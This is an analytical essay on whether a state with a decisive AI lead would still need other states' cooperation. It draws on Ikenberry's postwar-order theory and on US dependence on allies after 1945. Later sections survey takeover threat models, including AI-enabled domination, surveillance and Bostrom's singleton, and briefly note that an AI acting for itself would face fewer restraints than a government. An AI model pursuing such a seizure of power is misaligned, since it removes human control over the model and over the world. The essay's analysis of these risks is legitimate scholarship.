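# Would a State with a Decisive AI Advantage Still Need Other States' Acquiescence?

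## The postwar bargain and the AI advantage that would test it

Scholars of international politics have long asked whether the United States needed other states to go along with it, and a similar question would arise for a state far ahead of all others in artificial intelligence. In 1945 Europe's great powers were in ruins, Japan had surrendered, and no state had ever emerged so dominant from so large a war. The United States then led the founding of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, which set some limits on how it could use its power. One leading explanation is that ruling without the cooperation of allies and rivals would have been harder than accepting those limits. Automated armies, economies and surveillance might make ruling without cooperation easier, and if they made it easy enough, a dominant state would no longer have that reason to restrain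 itself.

### What a winner can do with its power

The explanation comes chiefly from the political scientist G. John Ikenberry. His *After Victory* (2000) starts from the fact that a great war leaves the winner with a "windfall" of power just when the old rules have collapsed. The winner can then dominate, using its strength to prevail in each dispute over who gets what; abandon the others and go home; or institutionalise, turning a momentary advantage into lasting rules that other states accept. Institutionalising is difficult because weaker states have to believe that the winner will neither dominate nor abandon them.

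A winner earns that belief through self-binding, which means accepting rules and institutions that limit how it may use its power. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept the result because it keeps its rights and can try again. Institutions between states can do something similar for weak countries if they stop the strongest one from turning its current lead into a permanent advantage.

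The winner can show this restraint out of self-interest. In *Liberal Leviathan*, a later book, Ikenberry argues that the leader receives the "acquiescence and compliant participation" of weaker states in return. Once they have accepted its rules, it does not have to keep spending on coercion. They also regard its position as more legitimate and resist it less. Finally, the rules can outlast the power that made them and go on protecting the leader after its lead has shrunk. Ikenberry likens this last benefit to the insurance that ruling parties in new democracies get by strengthening the courts before an election they expect to lose.

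Those weaker states could refuse to sign now and hold out for better terms once the leader has declined. But waiting would leave them exposed to an unrestrained leader. They may also value immediate gains more than the leader does, since the leader is giving up immediate returns for later ones.

Ikenberry's theory predicts less restraint when other states' behaviour matters little to the leader's interests, or when the leader doubts that they can keep their side of a deal. He uses this to explain why, after the war, the United States tied itself closely to Western Europe, where it wanted a great deal, but relied on separate bilateral pacts in East Asia, where it wanted less and was stronger. Restraint also depends on how long the leader expects its lead to last. In *Power and liberal order*, Ikenberry (2005) argues that only officials who thought American primacy would last forever would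 have an incentive to loosen such commitments. A large lead in AI could plausibly leave a state needing little from abroad and expecting to stay ahead.

An AI advantage could also make the bargain easier to strike. *After Victory* argues that a wider gap in power makes weak states more eager for limits on the strong one and leaves the leader better able to trade present gains for later ones. So the size of the lead alone cannot settle the question.

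Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to stay "as unencumbered as possible" while it locked other states in. It kept a veto in the UN Security Council, weighted votes in the IMF and the World Bank, and supreme command of NATO's combined forces. Historians dispute how far it bound itself. Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, argues that Washington did not set out to build a liberal order and that institutions mattered much less than many writers say. A Cato Institute analysis claims that the United States "did not bind itself with the rules of the system".

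### Acquiescence, consent and active help

Cooperation with a leading state can mean acquiescence, consent or active help. Acquiescence means that other states go along with the leader's position without resisting it, whether or not they approve or actively help. The Soviet Union acquiesced when it let a united Germany stay tied to NATO at the end of the Cold War. Consent means that a government also accepts the arrangement as legitimate and would keep to it even if nobody were checking. Active help means actions such as hosting military bases, selling scarce components or enforcing the leader's rules at home. During the Cold War, many client governments gave the United States bases and diplomatic support in return for aid and protection, and a government can do that solely for what it gets in return, without consenting.

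An AI lead might therefore end a state's need for active help from abroad but not its need for acquiescence, or the reverse. Robot factories could free the state from foreign suppliers while its data centres remained open to foreign sabotage. Or it might have weapons that made resistance hopeless but still depend on a single foreign company for the machines that make its chips.

Force can also produce acquiescence, because a country that submits under threat has stopped resisting. The leading state would not have to offer restraint in return for submission if other states' behaviour stopped mattering to it, or if compelling them took little effort. These are different claims about AI, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

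### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Applied to states, it means a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others and keep that position. Many weapons can devastate a country without giving anyone lasting control of it, and according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. The entry adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

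In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale proposes a more practical test. An actor has the advantage if it can, alone, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so. Bostrom's definition leaves out willingness, which makes it more useful here because the question is whether a state that could dominate would find it worthwhile.

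The closest precedent is the early atomic age, when, in pimpale's account, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers favoured a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up, but President Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. The episode shows how an enormous military lead can fall short of a decisive one when it is temporary and its holder is unwilling to use it.

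Experts disagree about whether AI could do better. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts their views into three camps. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" expect AI systems to take over AI research and build ever better successors, so that even a small lead would widen until nobody could close it. The leader would use that lead to develop new weapons and defences, and could disarm its opponents quickly and with little loss. Under the "extinction doctrine", progress is about as fast, but humans lose control of superintelligent AI (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field), so no state ends up holding the advantage. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor the military means to defeat all the others.

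The objections pimpale collects are more specific. If AI improves over months or years, several projects may advance side by side. New weapons need physical experiments, and armed forces need time to absorb them. A country under attack might still launch a few nuclear weapons. Secrets also leak. Each of these could be true to some degree without ruling out a very large lead, so it is worth asking what burdens such a lead would spare the state that held it.

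### The comparison, with numbers

Call V the value to the leader of getting its way. If it dominates, it obtains V and pays four costs:

Domination yields V − E − L − R − F

E is enforcement, meaning the soldiers, police, inspectors and officials who make others obey. L is the output lost when people and firms abroad withhold effort, goods or knowledge. R is the expected loss from resistance, which is the chance of sabotage, revolt or war multiplied by the damage it would do. F is future risk, meaning what the leader stands to suffer if its lead fades and the states it has bullied catch up. Together they make up the cost of ruling without cooperation.

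If the leader binds itself instead, it pays a single cost:

The bargain yields V − T

T is everything the leader concedes, including votes for other states, access to its markets, protection, and limits on how it uses its power. Self-binding benefits the leader when T is smaller than E + L + R + F.

E, R and F correspond fairly closely to the savings Ikenberry describes. L draws on another of his arguments, that a leader with a large, open economy comes to depend on its trading partners' policies. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the figures below only illustrate how the comparison works.

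| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| V, value of getting one's way | 100 | 100 |
| E, enforcement | 15 | 3 |
| L, lost output | 20 | 4 |
| R, expected loss from resistance | 10 | 2 |
| F, future risk | 5 | 1 |
| T, concessions | 30 | 30 |
| Domination yields | 50 | 90 |
| The bargain yields | 70 | 70 |

Before automation the bargain wins by 70 to 50. Afterwards domination wins by 90 to 70, and the bargain can recover only if T falls below 10, the sum of what is left of the four costs. (T might fall, since weak states facing so strong a leader could settle for less.)

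In the example, the four costs start at 50 and the concessions at 30, so AI automation must remove more than 20 points of cost before domination becomes the better course. Eliminating any one cost would not be enough, because even with L at zero the other three add up to 30 and the two courses tie. On these numbers, a leader with perfect robot soldiers but the same dependence on foreign labour, suppliers and goodwill would still do better to bargain.

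The bargain can also survive if just one cost stays high. Suppose that E, L and F fall as in the table, but a rival keeps a 1% chance of landing a nuclear strike that the leader would count as a loss of 2,500 on the same scale. R is then 25, the four costs add up to 33, and the bargain wins by 70 to 67. People who disagree about AI and world order often have different costs in mind.

The formulas leave out the option of withdrawing, which yields roughly zero because the leader gains nothing and spends nothing. This option becomes attractive when V is small. If the leader valued getting its way in some distant region at only 20, then before automation the bargain would yield −10 and domination −30, so it would do best to leave the region alone. After automation, domination would yield 10. Easier coercion could therefore replace existing bargains and also make it worthwhile to dominate countries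 that the leader would previously have left alone.

T is the least certain of the quantities. If the historians who doubt American self-binding are right, T was small. The postwar record would then be weaker evidence that a dominant state will give up a lot for cooperation. Machines would also have to lower the four costs further before the bargain stopped being worthwhile, to below 10, say, rather than below 30.

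Concessions also have to be believable. As Ikenberry notes, a powerful state that cannot credibly limit itself has little to offer in such a trade. He thinks binding institutions can make its commitments credible, especially among democracies. Schweller is sceptical of that idea in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of *After Victory*. The doubt would grow with the leader's strength. If an AI lead became so great that no treaty or alliance could hold the leader to its word, weaker states would have little reason to give much in return for its promises, and the bargain might disappear even though the leader still preferred it.

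For domination to become the easier course, then, AI would have to weaken several constraints at once. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would have to replace most of the people who enforce obedience. The leader's own machines would have to supply the chips, goods and skilled work that foreigners could otherwise withhold. The leader's defences would have to make sabotage, revolt and nuclear retaliation either very unlikely or survivable. And its lead would have to last, either because it kept widening or because the leader could stop every rival program.

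## What the United States needed from allies and rivals after 1945

At the end of the Second World War, the United States held about two thirds of the world's gold reserves and more than half of its manufacturing capacity. No other country had an atomic bomb until August 1949. Yet American officials spent the late 1940s asking other governments for ore, airfields, soldiers, customers and clerks. The idea that AI could end a leading state's need for cooperation depends on such needs having been real. Some were real, others were smaller than they looked, and the United States could meet a few with little effort.

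### Uranium from the Congo

The American bomb programme got most of its uranium from abroad. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, reports that the programme received 2,011 tons of uranium oxide in fiscal year 1948, of which 116 tons came from American mines, 206 from Canada and 1,689 from overseas. The main overseas source was the Belgian Congo, where the Belgian company Union Minière du Haut Katanga owned the Shinkolobwe mine.

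The United States and Britain bought the ore together through an agency, the Combined Development Trust. Paul-Henri Spaak (1944), in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador*, set out the terms three weeks after Allied troops freed Brussels. Belgium would arrange delivery of about 1,720 tons of uranium oxide and give the two governments first refusal on all Congo uranium until ten years after the contract ended. In return, they would supply materials for reopening the mine and give Belgium a fair share in any commercial energy they produced from the ore.

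The seller secured good terms on price. It insisted on a gold clause, which protects a price against a fall in the currency. American law did not allow one, so Britain accepted the clause for its share and the United States paid a 15% premium on its own, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* from late 1945. The Belgian government had to wait longer for what it had been promised. In May 1947 the U.S. Department of State acknowledged the promise about commercial energy but replied that research had not yet reached the stage where it would apply. In the *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*, from 1951, Belgium was still pressing for terms that recognised the Congo's interests, and it warned that hostile propagandists would otherwise speak of "economic imperialism".

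Britain was more difficult, because it wanted ore for its own atomic programme. According to Arneson's State Department summary, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, the two countries split all new ore equally from July 1946. Stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Some members of Congress wanted to make uranium a condition of Marshall Plan aid.

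Robert Lovett, then acting Secretary of State, told his colleagues that this would not work. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), he argued that no British government would give up so important a security asset for a sum too small to relieve its financial crisis. South Africa, another possible supplier, was outside the aid programme and already had gold and dollars, and Belgium had dollars too. Lovett also feared losing the goodwill of reliable allies as relations with Moscow worsened. The United States was the richest country in the world and its financial leverage was at its peak, yet its own diplomats doubted that money could force the sale of the material it most wanted.

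The United States negotiated for uranium and got nearly everything it wanted. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, reported that the United States would receive all Congo production for two years and that Britain would run down most of its stockpile of some 3,200 tons. Britain also gave up its wartime right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. The British delegation had arrived with instructions not to ship a single pound, but it changed its position after the Americans argued that nobody in the West would be safe if the American bomb programme faltered. In exchange, Britain got limited sharing of technical information, from which Lovett expected the United States to learn more than it gave. Lovett was promoting the deal to Congress, but Arneson later confirmed that the United States consistently received most of the ore.

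American planners considered seizing the Shinkolobwe mine. Marshall (1951), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of Defense (Marshall)*, reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff were studying the seizure of critical areas in the Congo, in case the Soviet Union overran Western Europe and a collaborationist Belgian government cut off supplies. But he thought the main danger was unrest among the Congolese, including the mine's workers, which would probably stop production. An American force could have occupied the mine, but it would still have needed workers to run it. Only one intelligence agent was working in the Katanga district. Marshall proposed asking Belgium for more troops and for measures to keep up local morale.

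The dependence ended mostly because ore processing improved. In December 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, announced that supply was no longer a worry because his staff had found ways to exploit the low-grade ores of the Colorado plateau, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects*. Wilson was describing what the country could do, though, and overseas ore still made up 72% of receipts in 1952, down from 84% in 1948, according to Hewlett and Duncan. By 1958 American mines supplied 39% of a total seven times larger than in 1952, and the buyers had told Belgium that they would probably stop purchasing Congo uranium after 1960. Onshoring (moving production of a good into one's own country) took more than ten years, even for a project with almost unlimited political support.

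### Airfields, soldiers and industry

The United States also needed air bases within range of the Soviet Union. Its first atomic bomber, the B-29, could attack a target somewhat less than 2,000 miles away and return. Moscow is about 1,500 miles from eastern England and well over 4,000 from New England. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in the summer of 1948, Britain let about sixty B-29s move to its airfields without a formal treaty. The atomic bombs stayed in the United States at first. In 1950, as Hewlett and Duncan record, the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to send the bombs' non-nuclear parts to British bases.

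In January 1948 Lovett had got Britain to give up its say over the bomb, but these airfields gave some of it back. Four years later, Harry Truman and Winston Churchill declared that using the British bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision. The promise was vague and did not cover bombers flying from elsewhere. Britain had good reason to ask for a say, because a country that hosts the aircraft will probably be among the first that the enemy bombs. Longer-range bombers and then missiles eventually weakened that claim.

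Europe's soldiers were harder to do without. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to roughly 1.5 million two years later, and Congress was reluctant to reverse this. Western intelligence estimated that the Soviet army had 175 divisions, though analysts later realised that many were badly under strength. The Western allies had about a dozen usable divisions in 1950. At a meeting in Lisbon in February 1952, NATO set a target of 96 divisions, including reserves. Only Europeans could have supplied that many soldiers. To persuade them to try, the United States had promised in the North Atlantic Treaty to treat an attack on any member as an attack on all, sent four more divisions to Europe in 1951, and put an American general in command, so that it would be in any war from the first day.

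The United States also needed to keep Europe's industry out of Soviet control. The diplomat George Kennan, who designed much of early American policy towards the Soviet Union, counted five places capable of producing modern military strength on a large scale: the United States, Britain, the Rhine valley, Japan and the Soviet Union. Only the last was in hostile hands, and he wanted to keep it that way. On this view, the United States could have managed without German steel but could not let Stalin have it. Automated factories at home would supply the steel, but they would not stop a rival from taking over the Ruhr.

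### Customers and dollars

In 1947 the United States sold about $10 billion more in goods than it bought, and its customers were running out of dollars. Their industries were only partly rebuilt, so they could not earn enough dollars by exporting. American officials feared that this trade would collapse, unemployment would return at home, and communist parties would gain from the hardship in Europe.

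An earlier attempt to deal with the problem had gone badly because American negotiators were strong enough to impose a condition that defeated the purpose of their own loan. The loan agreement of December 1945 gave Britain $3.75 billion at 2% interest, repayable over fifty years. In return, Britain had to join the new monetary institutions and make the pound freely convertible into dollars within a year of the agreement taking effect. Britain made the pound convertible in July 1947. Holders of pounds rushed to exchange them, Britain's dollar reserves fell rapidly, and the government suspended convertibility after five weeks.

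The Marshall Plan was gentler, providing about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, mostly as grants. The recipients had to plan their recovery jointly and set aside matching sums in their own currencies. They could spend these sums only with American approval, and the United States kept 5% for its own uses, such as buying raw materials. The United States also let European countries discriminate against American goods while they rebuilt, which was a real concession because it had been demanding open trade since the war.

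Exports of goods came to only 6 or 7% of American output in 1947, so losing some of these customers would have hurt some industries without crippling the country. The economic historian Alan Milward argued that Europe's shortage of dollars was a sign of a fast recovery, which was drawing in imports, and that Western Europe would have survived without Marshall aid. If he was right, the economic need was modest on both sides, and fear of the Soviet Union explains more of American generosity than fear of lost sales does.

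The British loan and the Marshall Plan together came to about 1% of American output between 1946 and 1951. This supports the historians who think the United States gave up little for its position, at least if one counts only money.

### Governing Germany and Japan

The best surviving estimate of the personnel needed to rule without cooperation comes from General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation of Japan. In January 1946, while Washington was considering whether to try Emperor Hirohito as a war criminal, MacArthur cabled that an indictment would provoke such resistance that he might need at least a million troops for an indefinite period and might have to import a civil service of several hundred thousand people. MacArthur wanted to keep the emperor, so he had reason to choose high numbers. But his superiors accepted the argument, and Hirohito never stood trial.

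During the occupation, MacArthur's headquarters gave orders and Japanese ministries carried them out. The occupiers removed about 200,000 people, mostly military officers, from public life but left most of the civil service in place. Few of the Americans could read Japanese, so they could hardly have collected taxes or distributed rice by themselves.

In Germany no national government had survived, and American officers at first governed their zone directly. Their effort to remove Nazis from public life produced some 13 million questionnaires, far more than they could process. In March 1946 they handed the task to German tribunals, which employed about 22,000 people and dealt leniently with most of the accused. Many former party members returned to their old posts as judges, teachers and officials. The United States had the legal authority and the troops to insist on a stricter purge, but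 it again lacked enough people who knew the country and could do the work.

### What Moscow could refuse

The United States mostly needed the Soviet Union not to interfere. It wanted Soviet forces to respect the boundaries of the occupation zones and to let Western troops and supplies through to Berlin, more than 100 miles inside the Soviet zone. It wanted the Soviet Union in the United Nations, since a security organisation without the other great military power would have been little more than an alliance. It also hoped for joint government of Germany and free elections in Eastern Europe, which would have required active Soviet help.

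The United States got some of what it needed from the Soviet Union. Moscow joined the United Nations in exchange for a veto, which the United States also wanted for itself, and extra seats for Ukraine and Belarus. American troops withdrew from the parts of Saxony and Thuringia they had captured, and Western garrisons moved into Berlin. Where the United States needed active help, it got very little. The U.S. Department of State's collection of documents on Germany describes 1947 as a year of steady deterioration in four-power control. Moscow also refused to take part in the Marshall Plan and made Poland and Czechoslovakia refuse as well.

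The Berlin blockade shows how much work a rival's refusal could create for the United States. A written agreement guaranteed the Western powers three air corridors to the city, but they had nothing as firm for roads and railways, which Soviet forces closed in June 1948. Over the next fifteen months, American and British aircraft made about 277,000 flights and carried some 2.3 million tons of supplies, while Berliners unloaded the planes and built a new airfield at Tegel. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The airlift succeeded partly because Soviet fighters never shot at the transports. Stalin had not consented to the Western presence in Berlin, but he acquiesced in it at the decisive moment because he feared war, and the airlift could not have continued otherwise.

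American military spending rose from about 5% of national output in 1950 to about 14% in 1953. The Korean War, which began with an invasion that Stalin had approved, accounts for much of the rise, and part of the added spending protected allies who would otherwise have had to arm themselves. Even so, Soviet opposition cost the United States several times more each year than it had paid to help Western Europe recover. A leader who wanted to use AI to save money would gain more from making a rival as strong as the Soviet Union harmless than from replacing allies.

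### Why the atomic monopoly did not bring compliance

The United States was the only atomic power for four years, but this did not settle its disputes with Moscow. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, expecting the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing.

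The arsenal was much smaller than most people imagined.

| Year | US weapons, Department of Energy count | US weapons, NRDC count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The lower figures come from the US Department of Energy (DOE) and the higher ones from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, compiled by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Even the lower figures overstate what the United States could have used at short notice, because in the spring of 1947 none of its bombs were fully assembled. A year later the Air Force had only about thirty aircraft able to carry them.

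Very few Americans knew this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law governing the programme, asking in 1949 whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". Secrecy may have helped a little by letting others imagine a bigger arsenal. It probably did not fool Stalin, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed him information about how fast the United States was making bomb material.

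A larger arsenal would not have been enough either. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. But they concluded that it would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor seriously hinder its army from advancing into Western Europe. Stalin could therefore still threaten Western Europe. The Americans could punish an invasion with atomic bombs but could not stop it that way, so they went on asking for European divisions.

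Diplomacy failed as well. According to the government chronology *Disarmament Negotiations*, the great powers had agreed in December 1945 to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed to it, presented the American plan in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, beginning with the mines, and have wide powers of inspection. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and working out the details of control later.

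Each government had reasons for the order of steps it proposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and halted its own programme while the United States kept its weapons for some years and its know-how for ever. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm with no way to check what Moscow was doing. The American lead made the American offer valuable but also hard to believe. At the end of 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. The U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) show that by December 1947 Lovett saw little hope of progress.

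The United States also tried to preserve its lead by buying up the world's uranium. According to U.S. Department of State minutes, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, said in late 1945 that the aim was exclusive control of every deposit. He knew of no high-grade ore in the Soviet Union and believed that using its low-grade ore would take a revolution in extraction. The Soviet Union mined low-grade ore at home, in Saxony and in Czechoslovakia, using enormous amounts of labour, some of it forced, and tested a bomb in August 1949.

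War would have been the remaining way to keep the monopoly. A few prominent people argued for it, and in August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, spoke publicly of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Truman disowned the speech. NSC-68, the secret strategy review that his advisers had finished that April, had already rejected the idea because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and because it probably would not work, since the Soviet Union could absorb the blow and still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It is hard to tell which reason weighed more, because Truman never faced the choice that a state with a truly decisive AI advantage would face, between its scruples and a war it was sure of winning.

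### Empire by invitation

The United States had to pay allies for what they supplied, but the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad pointed out in 1986 that many of them were asking for more American involvement than Washington wanted to give. He called the result an "empire by invitation". Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, pressed for an American military commitment from the winter of 1947. In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence treaty, partly to show Congress that Europeans would contribute to their own defence if the United States joined them. The United States entered an alliance with them a year later.

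The invitations came from governments, and not all of their citizens agreed with them. In France the Communist party, which opposed the American presence, won more than a quarter of the vote in 1946. In Italy a joint list of Communists and Socialists won 31% in 1948, even though the United States had secretly financed its opponents. Japan and western Germany were under occupation and had no opportunity to invite the United States. But in Britain, the Low Countries and Scandinavia the demand for protection was genuine, and it made cooperation easier to obtain, because a government that is afraid of its neighbour will ask for less in return for the use of its airfields.

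This complicates Ikenberry's account, in which the leader gains cooperation by limiting itself. Western Europeans gained a protector as well as a restrained leader, and they might have accepted somewhat less restraint if the Soviet army had been the only alternative. They also had to believe that the protector was less dangerous than the enemy. Allies could still invite in a state that no longer needed them, as long as some other country frightened them more.

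The table lists what would have to replace each kind of cooperation. Machines could most plausibly replace ore and airfields, and better technology largely replaced both within about fifteen years.

| What the United States needed | Who met the need | What it conceded | Machine capacity that would have to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Belgium and its mining company; Britain, by giving up its share | A price premium, mining materials, a promised share in commercial energy, some technical information | Automated mining and processing of poor domestic ores |
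| Bases near the Soviet Union | Britain and other allies | Protection and, in Britain's case, a say in how the bases were used | Weapons that can strike any target from home territory |
| Ground troops in Europe | Britain, France and other NATO members | A treaty guarantee, more American divisions, military aid | Robotic forces able to hold ground as well as destroy targets |
| European and Japanese industry kept out of Soviet hands | Western European governments; Japan | Marshall aid, tolerance of discrimination against American goods, help for Japan's recovery | Defences that protect distant regions, since factories at home would not deny these to a rival |
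| Export markets | Mainly Western Europe | Cheap loans and grants | An economy that can sell or use all its output at home |
| Officials to run Germany and Japan | Local civil servants, tribunals and the emperor | Immunity for Hirohito, leniency towards former Nazis, an early return to self-government | Administration, translation and policing that work without local staff |
| Soviet acquiescence in Berlin and western Germany | The Soviet Union, in part | A veto in the United Nations, withdrawal from Saxony and Thuringia | The ability to disarm a rival before it can retaliate or seize its neighbours |

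## The view that advanced AI would end the need for other states

General MacArthur's reluctance to govern Japan without its emperor fits an old idea about rule. Rulers are few and rely on many people to carry out their orders, so they stay in power only while enough of those people obey. Some writers on AI expect machines to replace these people. If these writers are right, a state with enough machines might no longer need anyone abroad to go along with it.

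### Why rulers have needed people

In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1548, the French law student Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man could oppress a million others. He answered that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands and borrows the rest from his subjects, who spy, fight and pay for him. He thought they could bring the tyrant down without striking a blow: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." In his account, five or six favourites share the tyrant's plunder, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more govern provinces or handle money, until millions have some stake in the tyranny. La Boétie thought palace guards mattered much less, writing that more Roman emperors died at the hands of their own archers than escaped danger thanks to their guards.

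He was writing mainly about tyrants at home, and it did not surprise him that a nation defeated in war would obey because it had to. But the victor's soldiers also have to obey someone, and David Hume discussed such soldiers in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). Hume wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". By opinion Hume meant people's beliefs that a government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that they have a right to their property. Fear could not replace these beliefs, because one man's own strength "can reach but a small way", so he can terrify a country only if other people already act for him.

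The philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), "No government exclusively based upon the means of violence has ever existed." She thought only robot soldiers could change that, since they might let one man with a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased. She distinguished power, which people have when they act together and which therefore needs numbers, from violence, which needs only tools. A government can outgun its citizens only while its soldiers are willing to fire. Once they stop obeying, the weapons can change hands within hours, as in the Hungarian Revolution. Foreign occupiers have the same problem, so they try at once to set up a local government that will support them. *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013) reprints the passage from her book *On Violence*.

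Arendt did not think robots would give their owner power in her sense. She argued that a gun can produce instant obedience but never willing support. Obedience might be enough for a dominant state that wanted only acquiescence.

### The substitution argument

The argument about AI extends Arendt's exception from soldiers to everyone else whose help a leading state has needed. Foreigners have supplied leading states, including the United States after 1945, with labour, soldiers, skill, information and administration. The argument's first step is that AI and robots could supply all of these.

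*Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes machines that could do most of the work a state now needs people for. Billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human, would supply the technical skill. Robots would supply the labour and build more robot factories. Robot armies and drone swarms would fight. AI systems could assess every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection, and millions of robotic police could act on the results. Aschenbrenner describes the surveillance and policing as a danger, because a dictator could use "perfectly obedient" machines to rule out coups and popular revolts at home. But the same machines could presumably watch and police a foreign population too.

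Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a similar argument about politics within a country. Strikes and civil disobedience might stop working if AI can replace the people who walk out, and a new ruler could replace even loyal supporters. If AI replaced La Boétie's six thousand officials, they could no longer bring the tyrant down by resigning.

The second step is that a foreign country loses bargaining power as the leader's cost of replacing its supplies falls. Suppose the foreign country can supply something at a cost of 20, while the leader would have to spend 100 to make it at home. The foreign country can then get concessions worth up to 100, which is 80 more than its cost. If machines cut the leader's cost to 25, that surplus shrinks to at most 5, and at 20 it disappears. The leader might still buy abroad, but a refusal to sell would no longer hurt it, so threatening to refuse would gain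 the foreign country nothing. In 1948 Britain could ask the United States for technical information in return for uranium partly because American mines still supplied so little. The same reasoning applies to soldiers and tax collectors.

States can also get concessions by threatening harm, and automated factories in America would not have made the Soviet army less dangerous. The argument therefore needs a third step, in which AI takes away other states' ability to harm the leading state.

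Aschenbrenner compares the leader's likely military advantage with that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose technology was twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because AI researchers would complete decades of weapons development in that time. He expects the advantage to extend to nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched. He also thinks the leader's economy could grow by tens of percent a year. At 30%, it would be almost fourteen times larger after ten years. Tom Davidson's growth model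 is one attempt to work out whether such rates are possible.

The leader would still need more than the ability to win a one-sided war like the Gulf War. Mateusz, who studied the idea for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the governments it wanted. To do better, the leader would need to be able to impose its will without causing more harm than it found morally acceptable.

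### From a decisive lead to a single world power

Such a lead could end in what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that this agency would be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to effectively control major matters such as taxation and territory. The definition covers a democratic world republic as well as a dictatorship. A singleton could also allow great variety beneath it, so separate countries might survive as long as none could challenge it.

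A state could reach this position in stages. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a leader far enough ahead in AI could interfere with its rivals' programs while it built an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. Bostrom writes that surveillance and other security technologies might then make the resulting order permanently stable by preventing any challenge from within.

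One objection is that the United States had an atomic monopoly and did not use it to take over the world. Bostrom's answer, which Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarises, is partly that bombing Soviet cities would have been appalling in human and moral terms, and very expensive. A country that could disarm every other country instantly, with no deaths or damage, would have much less reason to hold back. It might not need force at all if its AI could persuade other nations to give up their own systems for the sake of global unity. Bostrom does think human organisations face other restraints. States rarely gamble everything they have for a modest gain, and a group that seizes power has to worry about its own factions. He expects both to restrain an AI acting for itself much less than they restrain a government.

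Whether anyone could get so far ahead is a separate question. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's book, includes a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that new technologies usually spread because an inventor gains more by selling them widely than by hoarding them. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A large state would need a much smaller rise. One that produced a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, would equal all the others combined if it tripled its output while theirs stayed the same.

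### Winning first and then offering a deal

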